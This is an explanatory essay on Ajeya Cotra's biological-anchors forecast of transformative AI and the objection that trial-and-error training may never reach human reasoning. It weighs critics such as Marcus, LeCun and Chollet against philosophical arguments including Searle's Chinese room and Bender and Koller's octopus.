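# The objection that compute-based AI forecasts are too early because current methods may not reach human reasoning

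## How a compute-based forecast dates advanced AI

Compute-based forecasters estimate when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive by working out how much computation it would take to train such a system, then in what year somebody could afford to pay for it. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs of 2019 and 2020 used roughly 10^23 FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros.

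A persistent objection to compute-based forecasts is that AI systems acquire their abilities by trial and error, which may never produce everything that human reasoning does, however large the system and however long the training. If so, the necessary computation could become affordable long before advanced AI arrives, and forecasts that treat the two dates as the same would be too early. How much this weakens the forecasts depends on what they assume.

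The best-known compute-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, which she wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" is transformative AI, or AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that she made this concrete as a tenfold speed-up in growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The usual example is AI that could automate scientific research. The report was a draft, and the post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described its estimates as "very much in flux".

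### Training by trial and error

A neural network takes in numbers that represent something like a photograph or a sentence and turns them into numbers that represent an answer. It does this by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a program compares each answer with the right one, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have brought the answer closer, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. The standard version of this procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 lay summary of Bio Anchors, gives the example of a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat". After enough small corrections, the network sorts the pictures correctly, even though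 nobody has written down what a dog looks like.

Language models get their general abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. No one has to label the right answers, because each one is whatever comes next in the text. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on 300 billion word-sized pieces, which Cotra estimates would take a human about 3,000 years to read.

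Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer at each step but a person or program can score the result. The model attempts the task, and training makes the actions that led to a good score more likely. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft this way, after the equivalent of 400,000 years of play.

Developers often use both. In 2020 Cotra sketched how a company might automate customer service calls by pretraining a model on internet text, training it further on transcripts of real calls, and then applying reinforcement learning using ratings from customers and supervisors. Every stage is trial-and-error training in the sense that matters here, because it consists of attempts, scores and small corrections.

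A bigger network takes more computation to train, for two reasons. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition every time the network runs, so doubling the parameters doubles the computation per run. Setting more parameters also takes more examples. Longer tasks increase the computation further. If the model computes at a steady rate, a million attempts at an hour-long task take 3,600 times as much computation as a million attempts at a one-second task. But long tasks can sometimes be broken into short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has made a million attempts at writing the next sentence of an essay might write whole essays by repeating that step, without ever having practised on a whole essay.

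### From the brain to a training bill

Cotra put size and length into a single formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much as a human processes in one second, according to a 2022 summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research institute. For a language model, a subjective second is three or four words of reading, however long the hardware takes to process them. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must think or act before anyone can score one attempt. P is the number of parameters. Training requires K × P^α scored attempts, or data points, where the constants K and α describe how the need for data grows with the number of parameters.

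The value of F is based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions between its neurons. Each fires about once a second, and if each firing counts as one to ten FLOP, the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra took this figure from a separate investigation by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The usual objection is that it leaves out complicated processing inside neurons. Cotra told Filan that the brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so the processing inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much.

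Cotra then set the model's size at ten times the brain's, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She added a couple of factors of ten because human designs tend to be worse than their natural counterparts (a camera is bulkier and more expensive to make than an eye of similar acuity). She removed one factor because a model can be worse than a person at many things and still transform the economy. She acknowledges that the overall adjustment is a judgement.

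Cotra derived the number of parameters, P, from F, the model's FLOP per second. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed would need to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Cotra settled on a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

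Cotra drew on theory and the record of earlier training runs to estimate how much data is needed, and arrived at an α of about 0.8. The number of data points therefore grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. With K at 1,700, the value in one of her worked examples, a model of this size needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or two for every parameter. Since F and P rise together, a model ten times larger takes about sixty times as much compute to train.

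The remaining variable is H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. Deciding what counts as one data point is hard. For a language model in pretraining, it can be a single word, scored immediately. For a StarCraft model, it may be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. It could also be an hour spent on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer. Evolution is the extreme case, where an animal lives for years and is scored only on whether it reproduced.

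The choice of horizon has a large effect because H multiplies everything else. With the values above, a horizon of one second gives a training requirement of about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. A year contains about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a horizon of one year raises the requirement to about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, with the other values unchanged. This roughly accounts for the gap between the report's median estimates, which are 10^31 FLOP for short horizons and 10^38 for long ones. The match is only rough because those medians come from whole probability distributions, and the midpoint of Cotra's short range is about half a minute, not one second.

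When Cotra began the work, she leaned towards long horizons. She argued that a model that automates research must learn new skills about as quickly as a person, and that gradient descent is far less efficient than that. Researchers would probably have to use gradient descent to find a model with a faster learning process of its own, a technique known as meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals, with feedback about once a generation. Telling which of two similar models learns better might take months or years of experience.

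Several things could shorten the horizon. People can reward intermediate steps that they know lead somewhere good, as parents do with homework. A model can practise the short steps of a long argument one at a time. Behaviour learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, while a game lasts about twenty by Cotra's figure. It still beat strong human players because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra ended up very unsure which consideration would outweigh the others, and she noted that different intuitions about this drove much of the disagreement over dates among the people she had consulted.

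In 2020 no model could learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours, as people can. In one of her smaller calculations, Cotra estimated the cost of training one that could. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour. The formula then gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had spent that much on a model that learns video games, so the absence of one was very weak evidence of a limit in the method, though critics might read it that way. However, one could explain away almost any small model's failure like this, so the reasoning is hard to test without building large models.

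### The six anchors

Cotra considered several horizons and several ways of using the brain as evidence. She drew up six hypotheses, the "biological anchors" of the title, each of which estimates the compute needed for training from a different biological quantity, and weighted each by how likely it seemed to be correct. The estimates assume the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
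|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | The formula, with H from 1 second to about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and H of a year or more | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The formula, with H from about 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
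| Long horizon | The formula, with H from about 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that no anchor suffices.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because trained models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and partly because babies may be born with a good deal already provided by evolution. She still gave the anchor little weight, because if transformative AI needed so little computation, some company could probably have built it already. For the same reason, she ruled out every amount up to the 10^23 FLOP of AlphaStar and lowered the probability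 of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and about 10% in the short-horizon anchor, and barely changed the other anchors.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than finished brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that compact, because it would have to perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform at most about a hundred. She found the anchor more useful as a hint that only a small part of what a model learns needs the long horizon.

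Medium horizons got the most weight because tricks such as rewarding intermediate steps seemed likely to shorten a horizon of months to hours or days, but rather less likely to shorten it to seconds. These weights are the least certain part of the forecast. Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about them, with some people convinced that the lifetime anchor would work and others that nothing using less compute than evolution would. When she gave all six anchors the same weight, the median date stayed about the same, but the chances for the next five or ten years changed a good deal.

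### From a training bill to a date

In 2020, people could afford only the cheapest of these. Karnofsky estimates that training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on tasks that take days or months would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast's dates come from three trends that close the gap between the cost of training and what people can pay.

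According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's study for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that Cotra also assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling every two years at first. Cotra capped this spending at 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

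The last trend is algorithmic progress, improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less computation. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that by 2019 a network could match the image recognition of a 2012 system with 44 times less computation, a halving every sixteen months. She assumed a slower halving, every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI. She admitted that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blames it most for dates that now look too late. Cotra distinguished this steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, by which she meant a new idea that makes an impossible training task feasible.

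Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer can buy multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a company can buy four times as much computation as before, and new methods need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has gone up eightfold. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), cheaper hardware and better algorithms allow more organisations to train a model of any given performance, and allow every organisation to reach a higher performance than before.

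A rough calculation starts with Cotra's estimate that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Two halvings of the price raise that to 4 × 10^17 by 2025, so a $1 billion training run buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The medium-horizon median for the training requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 75 million times more. Suppose prices halve every two and a half years, spending doubles every two, and better methods halve the requirement every two (the fast end of Cotra's range). Effective compute then grows about 2.6-fold a year, and the gap closes in nineteen years, in 2044.

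By the same arithmetic, a tenfold error in the estimate of training computation shifts the date by less than two and a half years while those rates last. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year delays the date by about eighteen years, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling. Errors in the rates themselves can shift the date further. Hadshar replaced Cotra's expectations in the model with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. They expected prices to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4. The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090, with the estimates of training computation unchanged.

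According to Epoch AI, the full model, with all its anchors weighted, gives a 10% chance that the computation is affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision. Karnofsky gives slightly different figures of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The probability stays below 90% through 2100, partly because Cotra assumed that transformative AI will not arrive before then if no anchor suffices.

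Strictly, these dates estimate when somebody could afford the computation for brute-force training. Reading them as dates for transformative AI also requires assuming, as Karnofsky explicitly does, that the AI will probably follow once that computation is affordable. Cotra told Filan that affordability is a proxy that could err in either direction. Transformative AI might come sooner, through a collection of specialised models or some hand-written programming, or later, if developers lacked the data or practice environments that training needs.

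She defended the assumption by arguing that simple variants of gradient descent had already produced a wide range of useful behaviour, including language, and that the skills still missing in 2020, above all quick learning, might be missing only because the models were too small. She put the chance that 2020 methods would succeed with the long-horizon budget or less at about 80%, and could see how someone might say a third, but not much lower. The objection is to this assumption. A budget of 10^38 FLOP would allow an enormous number of scored attempts, but whether enough of them would produce a system that can do science depends on the method, so chip prices can't resolve the question.

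## The objection and the premises it needs

Karnofsky described the argument he heard most often for thinking the Bio Anchors dates are too early. Its proponents saw "no reason to think" that AI built with modern methods could learn everything a human does by trial and error, "no matter how big the model is and how much training it does". They also held that human brains reason in ways "unmatched and unmatchable" by any AI, unless researchers find fundamentally new approaches. They often added that AI systems only imitate reasoning by recognising patterns, without truly understanding anything.

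Those claims differ in strength. Someone who merely sees no reason to expect success should be less confident that transformative AI will follow once the computation is affordable. Someone who thinks success impossible should be confident that it won't. Only the stronger belief could support a flat statement that the dates are too early, and even then the argument needs further premises:

1. Transformative AI needs some human ability, R.
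2. Trial-and-error training cannot produce R at any scale.
3. R therefore needs a fundamentally new approach.
4. Nobody will find that approach within the forecast window, meaning the years between the making of the forecast and the date it gives.

R is a placeholder that people fill in differently. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a 2026 article for Scientific American, George Musser reported two candidates from veterans of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less than the entire internet. Ben Goertzel had been using GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. He found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and thought it lacked a creative spark.

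Even if Bach is right, transformative AI might not be delayed, because a system that learns inefficiently but has read a vast amount might still do good research. Goertzel's creative spark is a better candidate for R, because new science presumably takes some originality, though it is unclear how to test for it. Speed also matters more than Goertzel's remark suggests. Transformative AI is defined by how fast the world changes, so a system that did only what scientists already do, but much faster, might qualify.

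### Why a missing approach need not delay the date

If the first three premises are true, transformative AI cannot arrive before the missing approach does. But a compute-based forecast is too early only if the approach arrives after the forecast year. If researchers found the approach in 2040 and spent five years getting it to work at scale, it would be ready in 2045, seven years before the Bio Anchors median of 2052.

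A new approach would probably also change the amount of computation needed for training. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a follow-up for sceptical readers, Karnofsky raises the possibility of a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, that would let AI do nearly everything a brain does with less trial and error. That would make the forecast too late, whereas an approach that needed more computation than Cotra estimated would make it too early.

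Karnofsky's forecast shows that someone can doubt the training method without changing the date much. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by brute-force practice at very long tasks. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first and to attract money, data and attention. He expected researchers to keep improving the methods until some combination of systems could automate enough of science. He still gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, only a little later than the date Bio Anchors gives for the same probability.

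Anyone who makes the objection has to say which of the forecast's dates they dispute, because each date leaves a different amount of time to find the missing approach. Cotra's 10% date, 2031, is eleven years after the report's release, and her median is thirty-two years after it. If the missing approach arrived in 2040, a 10% probability by 2031 would have been too high, but the median could still be right.

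### How training might fall short

There are three quite separate reasons to doubt that training will produce R, and only one of them fits the wording that Karnofsky recorded.

The strictest view is that no amount of training would produce R. Karnofsky allows for this when he mentions tasks that "simply aren't learnable even by large amounts of trial-and-error". A single trained system with R would refute this view, but confirming it is much harder, because whenever a system fails, a larger one might have succeeded.

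A milder view is that enough training would work, but would cost far more than anyone can afford. At the growth rate in the earlier rough calculation, a requirement a thousand times higher than expected would delay the date by about seven years, and one a million times higher by fourteen to fifteen. Cotra's forecast already allows for this possibility by giving some weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors, so people who hold this view mostly disagree with her about the weights.

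Training might also work if a model could get enough attempts, but there may be no way to arrange them, and cheaper chips would do little to help. A model can attempt formal proofs millions of times because a program can check each one quickly, but a decision about which line of research to fund may take ten years to judge and can't be repeated under the same circumstances. Karnofsky thought that setting up a huge number of tries at the key tasks might be prohibitively difficult.

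The step from "training cannot produce R" to "R needs a fundamentally new approach" works only on the strictest view. If training is too expensive, cheaper computation and ordinary algorithmic progress may eventually close the gap. If training lacks attempts to learn from, people can build simulators, record experts at work or pay graders. That could be slow and costly, but it doesn't require a new theory of learning. Even on the strictest view, developers might fill the gap with an older method. Karnofsky notes that they could program parts of a system by hand and train the rest.

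Someone can also expect later dates while accepting that a large enough training run would succeed. The run may need to be bigger than the forecast assumes, because the brain may do more computation than Cotra assumed, or its design may be better than that of artificial networks by more than she allowed. The run may also be harder to supply, because chip factories or power stations may not keep up with demand.

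One way to tell the complaints apart is to ask which would remain if computation were free. Worries about brain estimates, chips and electricity would disappear. The belief that no amount of training works would remain, and so would most of the difficulty of arranging attempts. The belief that training costs too much would disappear, so it is closer to a dispute over Cotra's inputs than to the objection itself.

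### Which methods are current

The objection, as Karnofsky recorded it in 2021, refers to "modern-methods-based AI". The leading language models then were trained almost entirely through pretraining, and they normally began answering at once. GPT-3 reminded Karnofsky of a person talking without thinking very hard, with no more than a second of thought per word.

By 2026, developers had added large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining, especially on problems with checkable answers. Models also work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they use tools such as code interpreters. Musser notes that a language model can now call on other computational modules where it is weak.

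ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report from the organisation behind a well-known series of AI tests, illustrates how different such a system is. The testers ran Astra on unfamiliar games at six reasoning-effort settings and let it choose which notes to keep from one step to the next. In one set-up they also let it run code. Astra wrote its own search algorithms, planners and, for more complex games, small software libraries.

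François Chollet, who created those tests, saw a break between old and new methods when OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024. In comments that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Chollet wrote that language models that generate an answer in a single pass struggle with novelty. He thought o3 overcame this by searching through possible chains of reasoning while it worked on a problem, presumably with another model judging them.

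Suppose Chollet was right that no amount of 2020-style pretraining would have let a single-pass model cope with novel problems. A critic who said so in 2020 would have been right about the method. But because the remedy came four years later, well within a window that ran to 2052, this limit gave no reason to move the median.

Defenders of the forecast must be just as careful with dates, because a success in 2026 does not show that 2020 methods would have achieved the same result with more computation.

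It is also debatable how new the additions are. Cotra's 2020 sketch of a customer-service model already put reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, and a model that learns to reason at length because training rewards its successful attempts is still learning by trial and error. So the advance counts against anyone who said in 2020 that trial and error could never produce such reasoning, but supports anyone who said only that pretraining could not. Tools are a harder case because a code interpreter follows exact rules that people wrote, which the network did not have to learn to carry out.

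### What Marcus, LeCun and Chollet hold

Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet are probably the best-known critics of the idea that bigger models are enough. In their statements from 2025 and 2026, all three say language models lack something and look to a different kind of system to supply it. None of them argues in these statements that supplying it will take decades.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has advocated symbolic world models for nearly a decade. These are explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a program can manipulate much as people manipulate algebra, and he wants AI to combine them with neural networks. When Astra appeared, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was creating and manipulating such models in some of its most impressive work.

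If Marcus is right about what was missing, at least part of it appeared within six years of Bio Anchors. That makes it harder to argue that missing ideas will take longer to arrive than the forecast window allows. It may also weaken the claim that training cannot produce them. ARC Prize describes Astra's notation as a shorthand the model devised as it worked, so nobody seems to have written it by hand. Marcus warned that outsiders knew little about how the system works, and he called its robustness the key question.

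Marcus's remaining doubts are mostly about tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. He suspected that Astra would do best on tasks whose answers can be, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. After OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, he wrote that the system behind them could be a real step towards AGI, but could equally be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no generality outside mathematics (Marcus, 2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*). In November he read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a similar way (Marcus, 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*).

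This is closer to the worry about arranging attempts than to the claim that no amount of training would work. Marcus gives no year for AGI in any of these pieces, but he mentions a bet on ten tasks that he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As of September 2026, he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the tasks.

LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018, left Meta to build a different kind of world model at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul in October 2026, he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He granted that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable,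 but said most information about the real world is far less predictable. His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions.

The comparison favors the teenager, who comes to the first lesson with more than fifteen years of experience seeing and moving, and with whatever evolution supplied before that. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, also disputes the sharp distinction between language and the world. He argued to Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities.

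LeCun's position is also narrower than the objection. His world models would learn physical laws and causal relations, then use them to predict the effects of an action. A neural network that learns this from video or from its own movements is still learning through attempts, scores and small corrections. So LeCun rejects language models, and perhaps next-word prediction as a training goal, but leaves open what trial-and-error training in general can do.

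The ability LeCun says is missing matters more for transformative AI the more science depends on physical work. Theory and software require little handling of objects, while laboratory work requires a lot, although people could do it for a while. IT之家's report on the Seoul talk gives no timeline, but LeCun has built a company around world models and presumably does not expect to wait until the 2050s.

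Of the three criticisms, Chollet's is the closest to the wording Karnofsky recorded. In a 2025 talk, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that the era of getting intelligence simply by making models bigger was over. He said falling computing costs had driven the successes of the 2010s, and that the pursuit of size had blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence.

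Even then, the field had begun to move away from the method he was criticising. The Decoder also reports that he saw a shift in 2024 towards systems that adapt to a new problem while working on it. He wanted future systems to combine deep learning, for quick pattern recognition, with symbolic reasoning, for structured problems. According to Y Combinator's notes to a podcast interview, his company Ndea is trying a more radical approach that replaces neural networks with compact symbolic programs.

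Chollet's standard for AGI is stricter in one respect than the forecast requires. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed a hundred times as much practice as a person would not meet this definition, but it might still automate research if it could get that much practice.

When Chollet launched his latest test, he was still arguing that current models cope poorly with novel situations, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. Astra then did well on that test. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his AGI forecast forward, but it does not give the new date. The earlier forecast is compatible with his belief that general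 intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach, because such an approach could be found sooner than he had expected.

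## Whether understanding differs from pattern recognition

People who make the objection often add that AI systems only imitate reasoning, because they have learned which words tend to follow which without grasping what the words are about. Philosophers were debating versions of this claim long before language models existed. Most of that debate is about what understanding is, but forecasters need to know what a system without it would fail to do. Transformative AI is defined only by its effects, such as much faster scientific progress. If two systems would give the same answers, design the same experiments and make the same discoveries in every possible situation, then either both would transform the economy or neither would, even if only one of them understood anything.

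### Searle's room and Block's machine

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself alone in a room, knowing no Chinese. People slide Chinese questions under the door. Searle follows an English rulebook for manipulating the symbols and slides back answers so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that the right program would make a computer truly understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lays out the reasoning as follows: if strong AI is true, then some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

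The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the system as a whole understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Others think running the program might create a second mind in Searle's head. If someone asked him in Chinese what he had eaten for breakfast, the answer would not describe Searle's breakfast, so Searle's ignorance does not seem to settle whether anyone understood the question.

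Searle's Chinese room answers every question correctly, whether or not it understands them, because he set it up that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he was not attacking "weak AI", the view that computers are useful partly because they can simulate mental abilities. Transformative AI requires nothing stronger than that. Searle's argument sets no limit on what a program can do, although because it applies to programs of any size, it can sound like the claim that no amount of training would be enough.

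Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each new remark. The machine can converse sensibly about anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

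This argument does not rule out understanding in neural networks. Block accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, and that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would deserve credit for its answers. He denies intelligence only to machines that work like the look-up machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

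Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words and assumes, arbitrarily by his own admission, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation takes about a hundred sentences, so there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is fair for an argument about the concept of intelligence, but forecasters are interested in machines that people can build. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) discusses this weakness and cites a paper by the same author, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

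The language model GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion word-sized pieces of text, enough for 15 billion twenty-word sentences. Even if none of them repeated, they would cover only about one in 67,000 of Block's 10^15 sentences. A model that regularly answers new questions well must therefore be using a more compact method than looking up whole sentences.

Block also mentions a hybrid, which is closer to what sceptics suspect language models are. It would combine a modest store of memorised replies with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Block thought such a machine might do as well as most people in a typed conversation, since people get bored and lose track. But he also says such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of conversations it must handle. A hybrid should therefore fail as its tasks get longer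 and stranger, which people can test.

A language model that only imitated people also could not get far beyond what they had already worked out. Block imagines a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but he can never beat them both. AI systems have since found mathematical proofs that no person had found, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so they are not merely copying people as Jones does.

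### The octopus and the phrase book

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an argument that predicts failures in language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which is usually about something outside language. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but not what speakers intended by them, so they argue that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

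They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

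Bender and Koller distinguish their argument from Searle's by predicting that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, regardless of what passing it would prove. They gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Later models add such numbers easily. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. That version is much closer to Searle's room and no longer predicts that the system would fail.

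The weak step in the argument is the inference that a system that has never seen a stick can't give useful advice about sticks. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that a text-only model could not recognise a bear, but asks whether it is so unrealistic that it would suggest something creative to do with the sticks. Written language contains a lot of information about which things are long, stiff or sharp, and what people have done with them. Bender and Koller argue that the quantity of text is irrelevant because people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would follow if memorising were the only alternative to knowing what words refer to. A system might instead learn how the things that words describe are related, and use those relations to answer a new question.

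Even if the octopus argument is right, it applies only to some kinds of training. Bender and Koller exempt models that learn from more than text, such as photographs paired with captions or records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also concede that when computer code includes tests specifying what a program should output, a suitably equipped learner could gain partial access to the code's meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that the argument supports no strong prediction about models that developers train further on other tasks, or on images alongside text. Reinforcement learning goes beyond text alone whenever the reward depends on what happens when a program runs or a robot moves, so the argument gives no reason to think that trial-and-error training in general must fail.

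Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more precise prediction in 1988, when neural networks were tiny. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the observation that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this regularity systematicity and say that thought has it too. Somebody who had memorised a phrase book, by contrast, might know one sentence and not the other. They explain systematicity by saying that people build both thoughts from the same parts, which the networks of the time lacked. Those networks adjusted their connections according to how often things occurred together in training, so nothing in their design ensured that learning one sentence would bring the other.

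A system of that kind should have odd gaps. It might handle a familiar arrangement of ideas but fail on a rearrangement that any person would find equally easy, especially if the familiar one was far more common in the training data. Of the four arguments, this one offers the most for experiments to test.

Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a network can have structured thoughts if someone uses it to implement a Turing machine, an abstract computer that manipulates symbols on a tape. Their argument leaves open whether training could find such an arrangement by itself. They also object that a network cannot gain memory without changing its wiring, while a Turing machine only needs more tape. This objection applies only partly to the models of 2026, because they write out long chains of reasoning and keep notes, which they can read back without changing the network.

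### Whether people pass the test

Karnofsky doubts that there is a deep or stable distinction between understanding and pattern recognition. "'True understanding' might just be what really good pattern recognition looks like," he suggests. He thinks this partly because people who appear to understand something, himself included, often reason badly about it in an unfamiliar context. He regards true understanding as more of an ideal than a reality.

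A good test of whether understanding differs from pattern recognition is a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible faces show 3, 8, blue and red. The task is to work out which cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with an even number is blue on the other side.

The answer is the 8 and the red card. The 8 breaks the rule if its other side isn't blue, and the red card breaks it if its other side is even. Many people choose the blue card, but nothing on its other side could break the rule. Fewer than one person in ten typically solves abstract versions of the puzzle.

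In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version about drinking. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards stood for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved an abstract version. Both versions have the same logic, so most of the students evidently lacked a general grasp of "if" that they could apply to any subject.

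This supports Karnofsky, though less than it first appears to. Changing the story may also change the task. In the drinking version people look for rule-breakers, while in the card version they test whether a rule is true. Psychologists have found that people do especially well when the story involves policing a social rule, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. Also, people who get the card version wrong can usually follow the explanation afterwards, which suggests they had the ability but didn't use it.

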